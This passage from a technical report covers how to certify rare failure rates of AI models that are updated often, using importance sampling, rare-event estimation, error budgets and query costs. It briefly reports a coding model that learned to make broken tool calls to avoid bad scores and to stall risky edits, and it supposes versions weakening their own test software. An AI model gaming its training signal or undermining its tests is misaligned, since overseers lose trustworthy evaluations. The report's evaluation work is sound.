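An alarm means that the certificate may no longer describe the system in use. The safest response is to return to the last certified version while someone investigates, if the developer has kept that version and the change did not come from the hosting software or the users. Richter et al. and Chauvin et al. both present their tests as a cheap first check for deciding when a more thorough evaluation is worthwhile.

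The investigation should establish what changed. If the developer can prove that the change doesn't affect any decision, as with a new way of displaying tokens, the certificate remains valid. If the model, its prompts or its tools changed in any other way, the system is a new version and needs its own test on new queries, with its own share of the error budget. If only the traffic changed, the tester can recalculate the old bound for the new mix of requests, but will need new queries for any kind of request missing from the original test.

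Sometimes the investigation finds no change. The alarm may have been false, or the version may have been bad from the start and passed its test by luck. A retest can help show which, but like any repeated attempt it needs a new share of the error budget. If false alarms occur once per million queries, a full retest after each one would add at least 300,000 test queries for every million real ones, compared with about 3,000 if they occur once per 100 million.

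## Sampling methods that make failures appear more often

Changes in wording and token probabilities can be detected quickly, but they may be unrelated to rare failures. *Importance sampling* instead makes failures more common during the test by drawing queries or outputs from an altered distribution, then corrects for the alteration when calculating the failure rate. With a well-chosen distribution, it can measure a rate of one in 100,000 with thousands of queries instead of millions. Certifying that the rate is low still takes as many queries as ordinary sampling, because the altered distribution may miss some of the failures.

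### How the correction works

Let P(x) be the probability of query x in real use and Q(x) its probability under the altered distribution, or *sampler*. Each failure gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of queries. This is the same kind of likelihood ratio as in the reweighting of old logs, except that the tester now designs the distribution that produces the data. If the sampler draws a query 500 times as often as it occurs in real use, a failure on that query counts as one five-hundredth of a failure. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, as long as the sampler gives some probability to every query on which the version can fail.

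Suppose that requests to delete files make up 0.1% of an assistant's traffic. The assistant deletes the wrong files in 1 of every 100 such requests and never fails otherwise, so its failure rate is one in 100,000. The tester runs 10,000 queries, half of them deletion requests and half drawn from ordinary traffic. Deletion requests are about 500 times as common in this test as in real use, so each gets a weight of about 1/500, or 0.002. About 50 of them fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about five million queries to produce 50 failures.

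Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

variance / p² = (1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ].

Here n is the number of queries, r is the failure rate under the sampler, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. The first part shrinks as failures become more common in the test. The second part is zero when all failures have the same weight and grows as the weights become more uneven. In the example, r is 0.005 and D is zero, so the relative variance is 0.0199 and the relative error is 14%.

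The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Building this sampler requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate the sampler.

### Searching for inputs that cause failures

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a chosen token was the model's most probable next token on random inputs of several kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. In a reference sample of about four billion inputs, the chosen tokens came up between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, usually too few for ordinary sampling to find a single case. Importance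 sampling gave the best estimates. It used the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output, to find inputs that favoured the chosen token.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find any failing input. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines parts from different runs, so n runs produce n² artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider it promising, because importance sampling will probably return an estimate of zero when failing inputs are too hard to find.

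Gradient-based methods need access to the model's weights, but the method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) only needs to query the model. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and each template had about 100,000 variants. A few values caused most failures. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the errors made by the open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The sampler starts with all values equally likely. Over ten rounds, it runs a batch of problems and makes the values that appear in failures more likely in the next batch.

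For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the sampler matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer queries. For other model and template combinations, the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold. The 156-fold figure is for answers chosen by majority vote among 16 runs, and the query count excludes these repetitions. With votes among four runs, the reduction on the same template almost disappeared. Voting among more runs filters out random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which the sampler can learn to find.

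"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, the same threshold as in the running example. Kim and colleagues discuss much higher failure rates, from about 0.025% to 2.6%. When a model never failed on a template, the sampler had no failures to learn from, so they reported the ordinary zero-failure bound. After a million queries, that bound was 5.3 failures in a million at their 99% confidence level.

If a rare failure has milder forms, a tester can also approach it in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for extremely long or repetitive responses. To study length, the method runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small changes to these prompts, discards any change that brings the response length below the cut-off for the top 100, and repeats the selection on the new set. Each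 selection keeps a tenth of the prompts, so if 23% of the prompts reach the target length after three selections, the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or 2.3 in 10,000.

That was the estimate for responses of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort. It took 3,700 queries, in which ordinary sampling would on average have found less than one such response. Eshra and colleagues also report estimates from 200 queries, but only for behaviour that occurred on at least a tenth of the prompts. The method's average estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling in the four settings where they compared the two.

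These estimates do not describe real use, because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens. Generating the strings differently changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The method also depends on a graded measure of severity. If an agent either deletes a database or behaves normally, there may be no intermediate stage to select for.

### Sampling rare responses to one prompt

The methods so far look for unusual prompts, but a model can also fail by chance on a prompt that it usually handles safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers per request.

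To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw responses from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful output more readily. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With about 500 responses per prompt, they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's parameters. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, which are too few to test estimates of much lower probabilities well.

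Yang and colleagues measured much rarer events, down to one in a billion. They also used an altered copy, but they can train it without any examples of the failure, using only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. In most of their tests, on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, they estimated the probability that a particular token appears in a short output. They chose this event because the model's next-token probabilities give a precise reference value even when the event almost never happens.

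For tokens that appeared less than once in ten million outputs, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on the smaller model, 95% of them typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but a version well above the threshold could still appear to be below it.

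The outputs in these tests had at most 50 tokens. As with reweighted logs, the weights would probably be far more uneven for an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task.

Estimates for single prompts are also hard to turn into a failure rate for real use, because a small change in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues found a request that the model Phi-4 answered harmfully about once in a million times, and a rewording that raised the probability to 19%. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure 10% of the time and all others are safe, for an overall rate of one in 100,000. A tester needs 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones. Drawing 500 responses to each would take 15 million runs, 50 times as many as the zero-failure test. One response per prompt would be enough only if the sampler made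 nearly every dangerous prompt produce a failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than an altered copy. The method generates many responses in parallel. At intervals, it duplicates unfinished responses that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and reweights the responses to keep the estimate unbiased. On a prompt for which a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the best setting needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the standard deviation of the estimates was still larger than their average.

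### Why a low estimate is not a certificate

Suppose the assistant in the deletion example also sends private data to the wrong person in one in 20,000 of its other requests. Its true failure rate is then about six in 100,000. The test of 10,000 queries includes about 5,000 of these other requests, and there is a 78% chance that none of them fails. If none does, the tester sees the same 50 failures as before and reports a rate of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 14%.

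The estimate is still correct on average. If one of the other requests fails, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000. Over many repetitions, these large overestimates balance the more frequent underestimates. A tester who runs the test once will probably get an underestimate that looks precise. Yang and colleagues explain that the failures a sampler most undersamples have the largest weights and are the least likely to be sampled. The calculated error can therefore be most misleading for the worst samplers.

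To certify the model, the tester also has to rule out failures in the neglected traffic. As with updates that affect only part of the traffic, each region needs a share of the usual 300,000 clean queries proportional to its traffic. A region with 1% of traffic needs 3,000, and one with 10% needs 30,000. In the example, the other requests make up 99.9% of traffic, so they need about 299,000 clean queries. The tester ran only 5,000, which support an upper limit of 60 failures in 100,000.

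However many regions the tester divides the traffic into, they still need about 300,000 queries in total, in the same mix as ordinary traffic. If the tester takes queries from one region to search another more thoroughly, a bad version could have all its failures in the region that lost queries. Bishop and Povyakalo's scale factor gives the same result. In the half-and-half test, the other requests are only half as common as in real use, so 300,000 queries without a failure support a failure-rate limit of two in 100,000. Certifying the original threshold with this sampler would take 600,000. The tester can leave out a region only if it receives less than one query in 100,000 or if someone can prove that the version cannot fail there.

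Importance sampling is much better at rejecting bad versions, because missing some failures cannot make a good version look bad. Suppose a candidate deletes the wrong files in 5% of deletion requests. These errors alone cause five failures per 100,000 queries, while the threshold allows failures in at most 1% of deletion requests. According to the lower bound for sequential tests, showing that the candidate exceeds this limit could take as few as 73 deletion requests on average, compared with 74,000 queries from ordinary traffic.

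### Using an old sampler on a new version

A sampler that worked for the incumbent can also give an unbiased estimate for the candidate, provided that it covers all the candidate's failures. If the sampler chooses prompts, the weights depend only on real use and the sampler, so they are the same for every version. If it produces outputs, the tester has to recalculate the weights with the candidate's probabilities. The tester can also reuse outputs that someone has already judged, as when reweighting old logs, and this sample contains many more failures than the logs do. As with logs, the candidate must not have trained on these outputs.

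The variance is harder to control because an update may shift failures to queries that the sampler rarely draws. Suppose the candidate still fails once in 100,000 queries overall, but some of its failures no longer involve deletion. The table shows how many queries are needed for a relative error of 14% when the test mixes ordinary traffic and deletion requests in different proportions. Ordinary sampling alone would need five million queries in every case.

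| Share of the candidate's failures outside deletion requests | Test with 10% ordinary traffic | Test with 50% ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 505,000 | 110,000 |
| 10% | 5 million | 1 million |
| 50% | 25 million | 5 million |
| All | 50 million | 10 million |

If only one failure in 100 lies outside deletion requests, the test with 10% ordinary traffic needs 90 times as many queries as before. If half of the failures lie outside deletion requests, the test needs five times as many queries as ordinary sampling.

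Mixing in ordinary traffic limits the damage. If it makes up a share a of the test, no weight can exceed 1/a, so the test never needs more than about 1/a times as many queries as ordinary sampling. Compared with using no ordinary traffic, a share of 50% less than doubles the number of queries needed when the sampler works perfectly, and greatly reduces it when some failures have moved. Kim and colleagues tried shares of 10%, 30% and 50% and found broadly similar efficiency gains with all three.

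Angell and colleagues use a related safeguard for outputs, blending the original model's probabilities into the altered copy's at each token. The copy can then produce every output the original can. However, this limits the weight to 1/a per token, where a is the original's share of the blend, so the limit for a response of n tokens is (1/a)^n. The tester can limit the whole response's weight to 1/a by instead choosing at random, before each response, whether the original (with probability a) or the copy will write it.

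The mixture increases the effect of each false alarm the judge raises on an ordinary query. If the judge wrongly flags one sound output in 1,000, it flags about five from the 5,000 ordinary queries in the half-and-half test. Each has a weight of 2, so together they raise the estimate by one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the threshold. Someone therefore has to reread the flagged outputs, starting with the most heavily weighted.

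To check whether an old sampler still suits a new version, the tester can calculate the *effective sample size* of the failures:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Fifty failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If one ordinary query with a much larger weight of 2 also fails, the effective sample size of the 51 failures is only 1.1. When failures are rare in the sample, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so it rises from 14% to about 95%. If the effective sample size is low, the tester should retune the sampler or collect more data. A high value is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the formula includes only failures that appeared in the sample. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to guide training but warn that it can stay high when the sampler has missed whole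 groups of failures.

The experiments above built each sampler for the model under test, so they don't directly show how well a sampler transfers to the next version. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and changed the definition of failure. They ran Angell and colleagues' method on a small story-writing model, using a sampler tuned to highly toxic stories, and the estimate was off by 3% from the reference value. They then counted milder stories as failures too, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Reusing the same samples gave an estimate of 12.1 in 100,000, 58% too low. Their own method, which samples from the unaltered model, had an error of about 2% or less in its best settings, but a new version would have to generate all the responses again.

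A new definition of failure, like a new model version, can add failures that the sampler wasn't tuned to find. The two changes are different, though, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competing method.

An old sampler is especially likely to miss a new version's failures after a repair. Kim and colleagues suggest using the inputs their sampler finds to train the model or add safeguards. Eshra and colleagues suggest doing the same with their prompts, then measuring the same behaviour again. If the repair works, the old sampler concentrates on requests that the new version now handles well, and any remaining failures are elsewhere (last row of the table). Rerunning the old sampler can show whether the known failures have gone, but finding others requires a new search or ordinary queries.

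Retuning takes much less computation than certification in most of these methods. Kim and colleagues' ten rounds take between 5,000 and a million queries, depending on batch size, and the tester can reuse them for the estimate. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of their prompts to choose one altered copy of each model, then use that copy for all the prompts. The choice depends on finding some harmful responses, so it becomes harder as failures become rarer. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem but have to train a copy for each kind of failure. Eshra and colleagues' staged search starts again with every model. It took 1,900 to 3,700 queries for behaviour that occurred on fewer than a tenth of the prompts.

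A developer could therefore run the old sampler on each candidate first and, if the candidate passes, retune the sampler and search again. The developer would then run 300,000 ordinary queries only on candidates that pass both searches.

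## Whether a fixed query budget keeps pace with frequent updates

Small searches can rule out many bad candidates, but certifying each version still takes about 300,000 ordinary queries. That is manageable for a few releases a year. If a model changes every day or every hour, the developer has to increase the query budget, certify fewer versions or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Why the total grows with the number of versions

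The argument against a fixed total budget has four steps:

1. An update can change the failure rate by any amount, so the rate of one version puts no limit on the rate of the next.
2. Queries to one version are therefore no evidence about another.
3. Without evidence from other versions, certifying a version takes at least 300,000 queries on average, even if it never fails.
4. The total therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of versions, and a fixed total certifies only finitely many.

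The figure of 300,000 is the lower bound for testing a single version, but it can be extended to a series. Two series of versions could be identical except that the 40th version never fails in one and fails slightly too often in the other. Queries to the other versions would have the same results in both series, so the tester can tell the two apart only by querying the 40th version, at least 300,000 times on average. The same reasoning applies to every other version, and the averages add up however the tester orders or interleaves the tests. Certifying 100 flawless versions therefore takes at least 30 million queries on average. If each version fails once in a million queries, that minimum rises to 45 million.

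A lifetime guarantee does not necessarily raise this minimum, because the tester can reuse the whole 5% error allowance after every success, which keeps each test at 300,000 queries. But the first rejection ends the series. If every version fails once in a million queries, the tester would issue fewer than three certificates on average before a rejection.

The claim that versions are unrelated is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, since most updates are small and successive versions behave alike. However, the tester needs a link between versions that limits rare failures, and even small updates can have unintended effects. While training Cursor's coding model, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits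 by asking the user questions. The developers noticed this second problem because monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits. They would have been much less likely to notice a new habit that appeared once in 100,000 tasks.

The argument fails when the link between versions holds by construction, as when a tester has certified the worst choice from a fixed list of actions. Merely believing that the new version is no worse is not enough, because borrowing earlier test results on that basis gives up control of the error rate.

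### What a fixed budget per version can certify

Developers are more likely to have a fixed budget for each version than a fixed total for all versions. With 300,000 queries per version, a tester can keep testing new versions against the threshold of one in 100,000 indefinitely, at a 5% error level for each test, but the risk of a false certificate accumulates. Sun and colleagues calculate that if every candidate is bad, the chance of at least one false certificate exceeds one half after 14 updates. With an error level of 0.5% per test, this takes 139 updates. For a model that changes every five hours, 14 updates take about three days and 139 take about a month.

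A tester who wants a lifetime guarantee from the same 300,000 queries has to relax the threshold as the versions accumulate. The lowest failure rate that n clean queries can certify for version k is

pₖ ≈ ln(1/δₖ) / n.

With the open-ended schedule δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²) and a lifetime error of 5%, this gives:

| Version | Failure rate that 300,000 clean queries can certify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
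| 10 | 2.7 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 4.2 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 in 100,000 |

The certifiable rate worsens slowly, and a model that changed every hour would take about 14 months to reach version 10,000. The tester can no longer rule out that the later versions are worse, though they may not be.

If the tester insists on the original threshold, the lifetime guarantee and a fixed number of queries, the number of certificates is finite, as explained earlier. The proof by Wu and colleagues also shows that the expected number is at most

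C × δ,

where δ is the lifetime error and C is the largest factor by which a test record can be more probable for a good version than for one at the threshold. For 300,000 clean queries, C is about 20. With a lifetime error of 5%, the tester can expect to issue at most one certificate. The bound assumes that the error levels have a fixed sum, so it does not apply to recycling.

This limit rises quickly with the budget. With a million queries per version, C is about 22,000 and the limit is 1,100 certificates. With two million, the limit is 24 million certificates, enough for hourly updates over more than 2,700 years. A tester can reach these limits by fixing the number of versions in advance and dividing the error equally among them. Ten years of hourly updates, or 87,600 versions, would take 1.44 million queries per version, less than five times as many as a single test at 5% needs. The lifetime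 guarantee therefore adds only moderately to the queries per version, and the total is large mainly because there are so many versions.

A fixed budget is more restrictive when it is too small even for the first few tests. Wu and colleagues' simulations had a limit of 512 observations. With that limit, no test could have accepted a particular small improvement more than 73% of the time at an error level of 5%, or more than 4% of the time at the stricter level for the 40th attempt. If the tester can add data, the amount needed grows slowly. For an update that adds no errors, Sun and colleagues need 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario at the first update and 4,050 at the thousandth.

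### The total for 100 versions

The table compares the totals for several of the guarantees described earlier, at the threshold of one in 100,000, assuming that every version passes without a failure.

| Guarantee | 100 versions | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error for each version separately | 30 million | 300 million |
| 5% lifetime error, open-ended schedule with recycling | 35 million | 349 million |
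| At most 5% of certificates expected to be false | 40 million | 399 million |
| 5% lifetime error, equal shares | 76 million | 990 million |
| 5% lifetime error, open-ended schedule | 108 million | 1.53 billion |

When the number of tests is known, dividing the lifetime error equally among them requires the fewest queries. The total number of queries falls as the product of the error levels rises, and for a fixed sum, that product is largest when the levels are equal. The open-ended schedule needs about 40% more queries for 100 versions, but the tester never has to decide when the series will end.

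Suppose a developer can run a million test queries a day, or 365 million a year. That is enough to certify about 1,200 versions a year if each test has a 5% chance of error, 405 if a 5% chance of error for the whole year is split equally among the versions, or 284 in the first year of the open-ended schedule. Under that schedule, the number falls each year because each test takes longer than the one before.

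### What frequent updates cost

Most providers of language models release a new model only every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). By contrast, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collect the data for the next training step. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor could release a new version of its larger coding model every five hours.

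An agent that remembers earlier tasks may change even faster. Sun and colleagues count an agent as a new version whenever its memory grows, so an agent that adds a note after every task would need a new certificate each time. No budget could cover that, and Sun and colleagues require the memory to stay frozen between updates.

The price of a query depends on the model and the length of the task. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists Claude Opus 4.7, no longer the newest Claude model, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At these prices, a short question with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.75 cents, and a coding task with 140,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens costs one dollar. Input accounts for 70% of that dollar, close to the share that Cursor sees. The table applies these example costs to several update frequencies. Its last three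 columns split a 5% error for the whole year into equal shares.

| New version | Queries per day, 5% error per version | Queries per day, 5% error per year | Daily cost, short questions | Daily cost, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 10,000 | 18,000 | $320 | $18,000 |
| Every day | 300,000 | 890,000 | $16,000 | $890,000 |
| Every five hours | 1.4 million | 5.0 million | $88,000 | $5.0 million |
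| Every hour | 7.2 million | 29 million | $510,000 | $29 million |

These costs do not include a judge. For short questions, a large company could pay for daily and perhaps hourly certification. For coding tasks, monthly certification would cost $6.6 million a year, and daily certification would cost over $300 million. A company that runs its own model pays less than these list prices, but it still needs the computing capacity.

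Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so each version served roughly 25 to 33 million. A test of 300,000 queries is about 1% of a version's traffic, or just over a minute of requests. With a 5% error for the whole year, testing would take 3% to 5% of the traffic. Running the queries would therefore be feasible, and Cursor could test each candidate on copies of real requests without showing users the results. Users' reactions could not replace a judge, however, because they only show whether someone accepted a suggestion, and a person can accept code with a dangerous fault in it.

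The comparison is less favourable for the larger coding model. Each of its training cycles begins with billions of tokens from users, and testing it on 300,000 coding tasks of the size assumed above would take another 46 billion tokens.

For small models, certification can be much faster than training. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, comparing two versions on 25,000 random draws took 31 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, 300,000 comparisons would take just over six minutes, while training the three candidates for that round took 70 minutes. The comparisons were fast because each image needed very little computation and already had a label.

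### Certifying only some of the versions

A developer can let a model change every hour but certify and deploy only one version a day. If the total chance of error over a year is limited to 5%, this cuts the daily requirement from 29 million queries to 890,000. The saving is more than 24-fold because the 5% is divided among fewer tests, so each test needs fewer queries. The certificate is as strong as before, since the tester freezes the chosen version and tests its behaviour directly, regardless of earlier versions.

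The developer has to keep the other 23 versions away from users and from anything they could damage. That may be difficult if those versions are writing the next ones, because they need code and computers for that work. Users also wait longer for improvements.

This schedule also conflicts with the way Cursor trains its models. Jackson and colleagues want each training step to use data from the version they are training, which requires deploying every new version. Using data from an older version makes training harder and increases the risk that the model keeps optimising a behaviour after it stops being useful. A developer who certifies once a day would have to accept these disadvantages or collect the training data in a simulated environment, which reproduces real users less well.

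Batching is similar, but the developer holds back the changes themselves and installs them together, so ten changes need one certificate instead of ten. For example, an agent could write notes about its tasks all day and load them into its memory once, after a test of the version that contains them all.

The drawback of batching is that one bad change makes the whole batch unacceptable. If each change independently has a 5% chance of raising the failure rate above the threshold, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one that does. Several acceptable changes can also add up to an unacceptable one. If each of 11 changes adds one failure per million queries, the batch exceeds the threshold, though each change alone would be well within it.

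After a failed test, the developer has to find the cause, for example by testing a version with only half of the changes. Each of these tests uses some of the error budget. Removing the bad change creates a new version, which needs its own certificate because changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. Batching therefore helps most when bad changes are rare and easy to identify.

### Testing only what changed

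Testing in proportion to the size of an update would save far more queries, but only if a router or a proof guarantees that the update affects no more than a known share of traffic.

A description of an update's purpose is a poor substitute for testing it. Besides their own updates, Usama and Qadir examined ten publicly available fine-tuned models, which changed 6% to 14% of decisions across a wide range of questions. One model, adapted to Russian, changed 14.1% of its decisions on English questions.

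They also tried two ways to predict which decisions an update would change. Asking a language model whether a question fell within the update's stated scope was about as accurate as guessing. A trial run with a quarter of the training steps gave much better predictions in most cases. Even so, to keep changes outside the declared region to 5%, the region had to contain 19% to 40% of all traffic.

Testing only that region would take 60% to 81% fewer queries, but up to one in 20 decisions elsewhere could still have changed. With a failure threshold of one in 100,000, the update could have caused thousands of times the permitted number of failures in the untested places.

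### Screening and parallel testing

Screening saves relatively few queries because a bad candidate usually fails early in an ordinary test. Suppose a developer proposes 100 candidates, where every tenth is flawless and the other 90 each fail once in 1,000 queries. Rejecting those 90 at their first failure takes about 90,000 queries. Certifying the ten flawless ones under the open-ended schedule takes 11.1 million, because they are attempts 10, 20 and so on up to 100.

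Screening helps mainly by protecting the error budget. If the developer first runs up to 10,000 separate queries on each candidate and discards any candidate that fails, this removes nearly all the bad candidates before the formal test. The ten good ones become the first ten attempts. Certifying them takes 6.5 million queries, and screening adds about 190,000. The developer must not count the screening queries again in the formal test, because they determined which candidates reached it.

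A screen catches few candidates whose failure rates are just above the threshold. A candidate that averages two failures per 100,000 queries has an 82% chance of passing 10,000 queries without a failure. Rejecting it in the formal test then takes another 50,000 queries on average.

Screening can also discard good candidates or leave few errors for the formal test to catch. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a four-observation screen passed only 39% of small improvements. In their numerical-integration experiment, a screen alone made no errors under the stricter of two accuracy requirements. Adding the formal test more than tripled the number of evaluations without improving the final result, although the screen alone provided no guarantee.

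Running queries in parallel shortens the test without reducing the total compute it needs. At one query per second each, 1,000 copies of the model can run 300,000 queries in five minutes, while a single copy would take three and a half days. If each query is an hour-long task, 10,000 copies take 30 hours. With hourly updates, about 30 versions would then be under test at any time, which would keep 300,000 copies running constantly.

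When tests overlap, the model may build 30 further versions before the tester discovers a fault in the first, and all of them may have inherited that fault. The tester also can't reuse an error level until its test has ended, so 30 simultaneous tests need separate shares of the error budget. Dividing one level equally among them adds about 340,000 queries to each test, which more than doubles the number needed for a test at 5%.

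### Versions that are soon replaced

One could object that a version used for only an hour does not need its own certificate. If users care about the total number of failures over a year, it matters little which version caused them, and the tester only has to limit the average failure rate.

This would almost completely remove the query-budget problem. The tester could draw 300,000 queries over the year in proportion to real use, and a clean result would bound the average failure rate at one in 100,000, however many versions there had been. With hourly updates, that is about 34 queries per version. For failures that each do a similar, small amount of harm, such as a poor code suggestion, this approach is reasonable, and certifying every version separately would waste much computation.

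The average allows very uneven results, though. If the service answers a billion queries in the year, an average of one failure in 100,000 allows 10,000 failures, and all of them could happen in the same hour. The version used in that hour would fail on almost 9% of its queries, and 34 test queries would still have about a 4% chance of all succeeding. The tester also knows the year's average only at the end of the year, after the failures have happened.

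A short-lived version may still have many users. If a version of Tab served 30 million requests in the two hours before it was replaced, it would cause 300 failures at the permitted rate and 30,000 at a rate of one in 1,000.

The objection is stronger for a version that gets little use. If a version will answer only 1,000 queries, certifying a failure rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 test queries, 300 times as many as it will ever answer. A limit of one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 and keeps the expected number of failures to at most one. Across thousands of such versions, however, that could add up to thousands of failures.

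Instead of relying only on an average, a tester can limit the total number of failures by certifying each version at its own threshold, with a 5% error for each test. This takes the fewest test queries when the number for each version is proportional to the square root of its expected use, so a version with 100 times as much use gets ten times as many test queries. For example, suppose one version answers ten million queries and 99 others answer 100,000 each. Testing the first with 1.64 million queries and each of the others with 164,000 takes 17.9 million in total. Certifying all 100 at a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take 30 million and permit the same total number of failures. The developer has to predict how many queries each version will answer and stop using the version when it reaches that number.

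Certifying every version also limits the overall share of wrong decisions. Sun and colleagues prove that if all versions pass continual validation, this share is unlikely to be much above the limit for a single version. With their settings, the chance that more than 6.5% of 10,000 decisions are Type I errors is at most about 0.5%. But this result assumes that every version is certified, so it doesn't justify skipping any.

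The best reply to the objection is that some failures are irreversible. An average lets good performance at other times offset each failure, but a year of correct answers does not restore a company's deleted backups or make leaked medical records private again. For a self-modifying model, the damage can also outlast the version that caused it. A version that exists for an hour may write faulty code that its successors keep using for months, or weaken the software meant to test them.

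A developer can divide the work according to the harm a failure could cause. New versions could answer questions and propose actions after a quick screen, while only a certified version may delete data, send messages or change the testing software. If the model changes every hour but only one version a day gets those permissions, the tester needs 890,000 queries a day to certify that version, plus a small sample to monitor the average failure rate of the others. Software that no version can change has to grant the permissions, and the developer has to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible.
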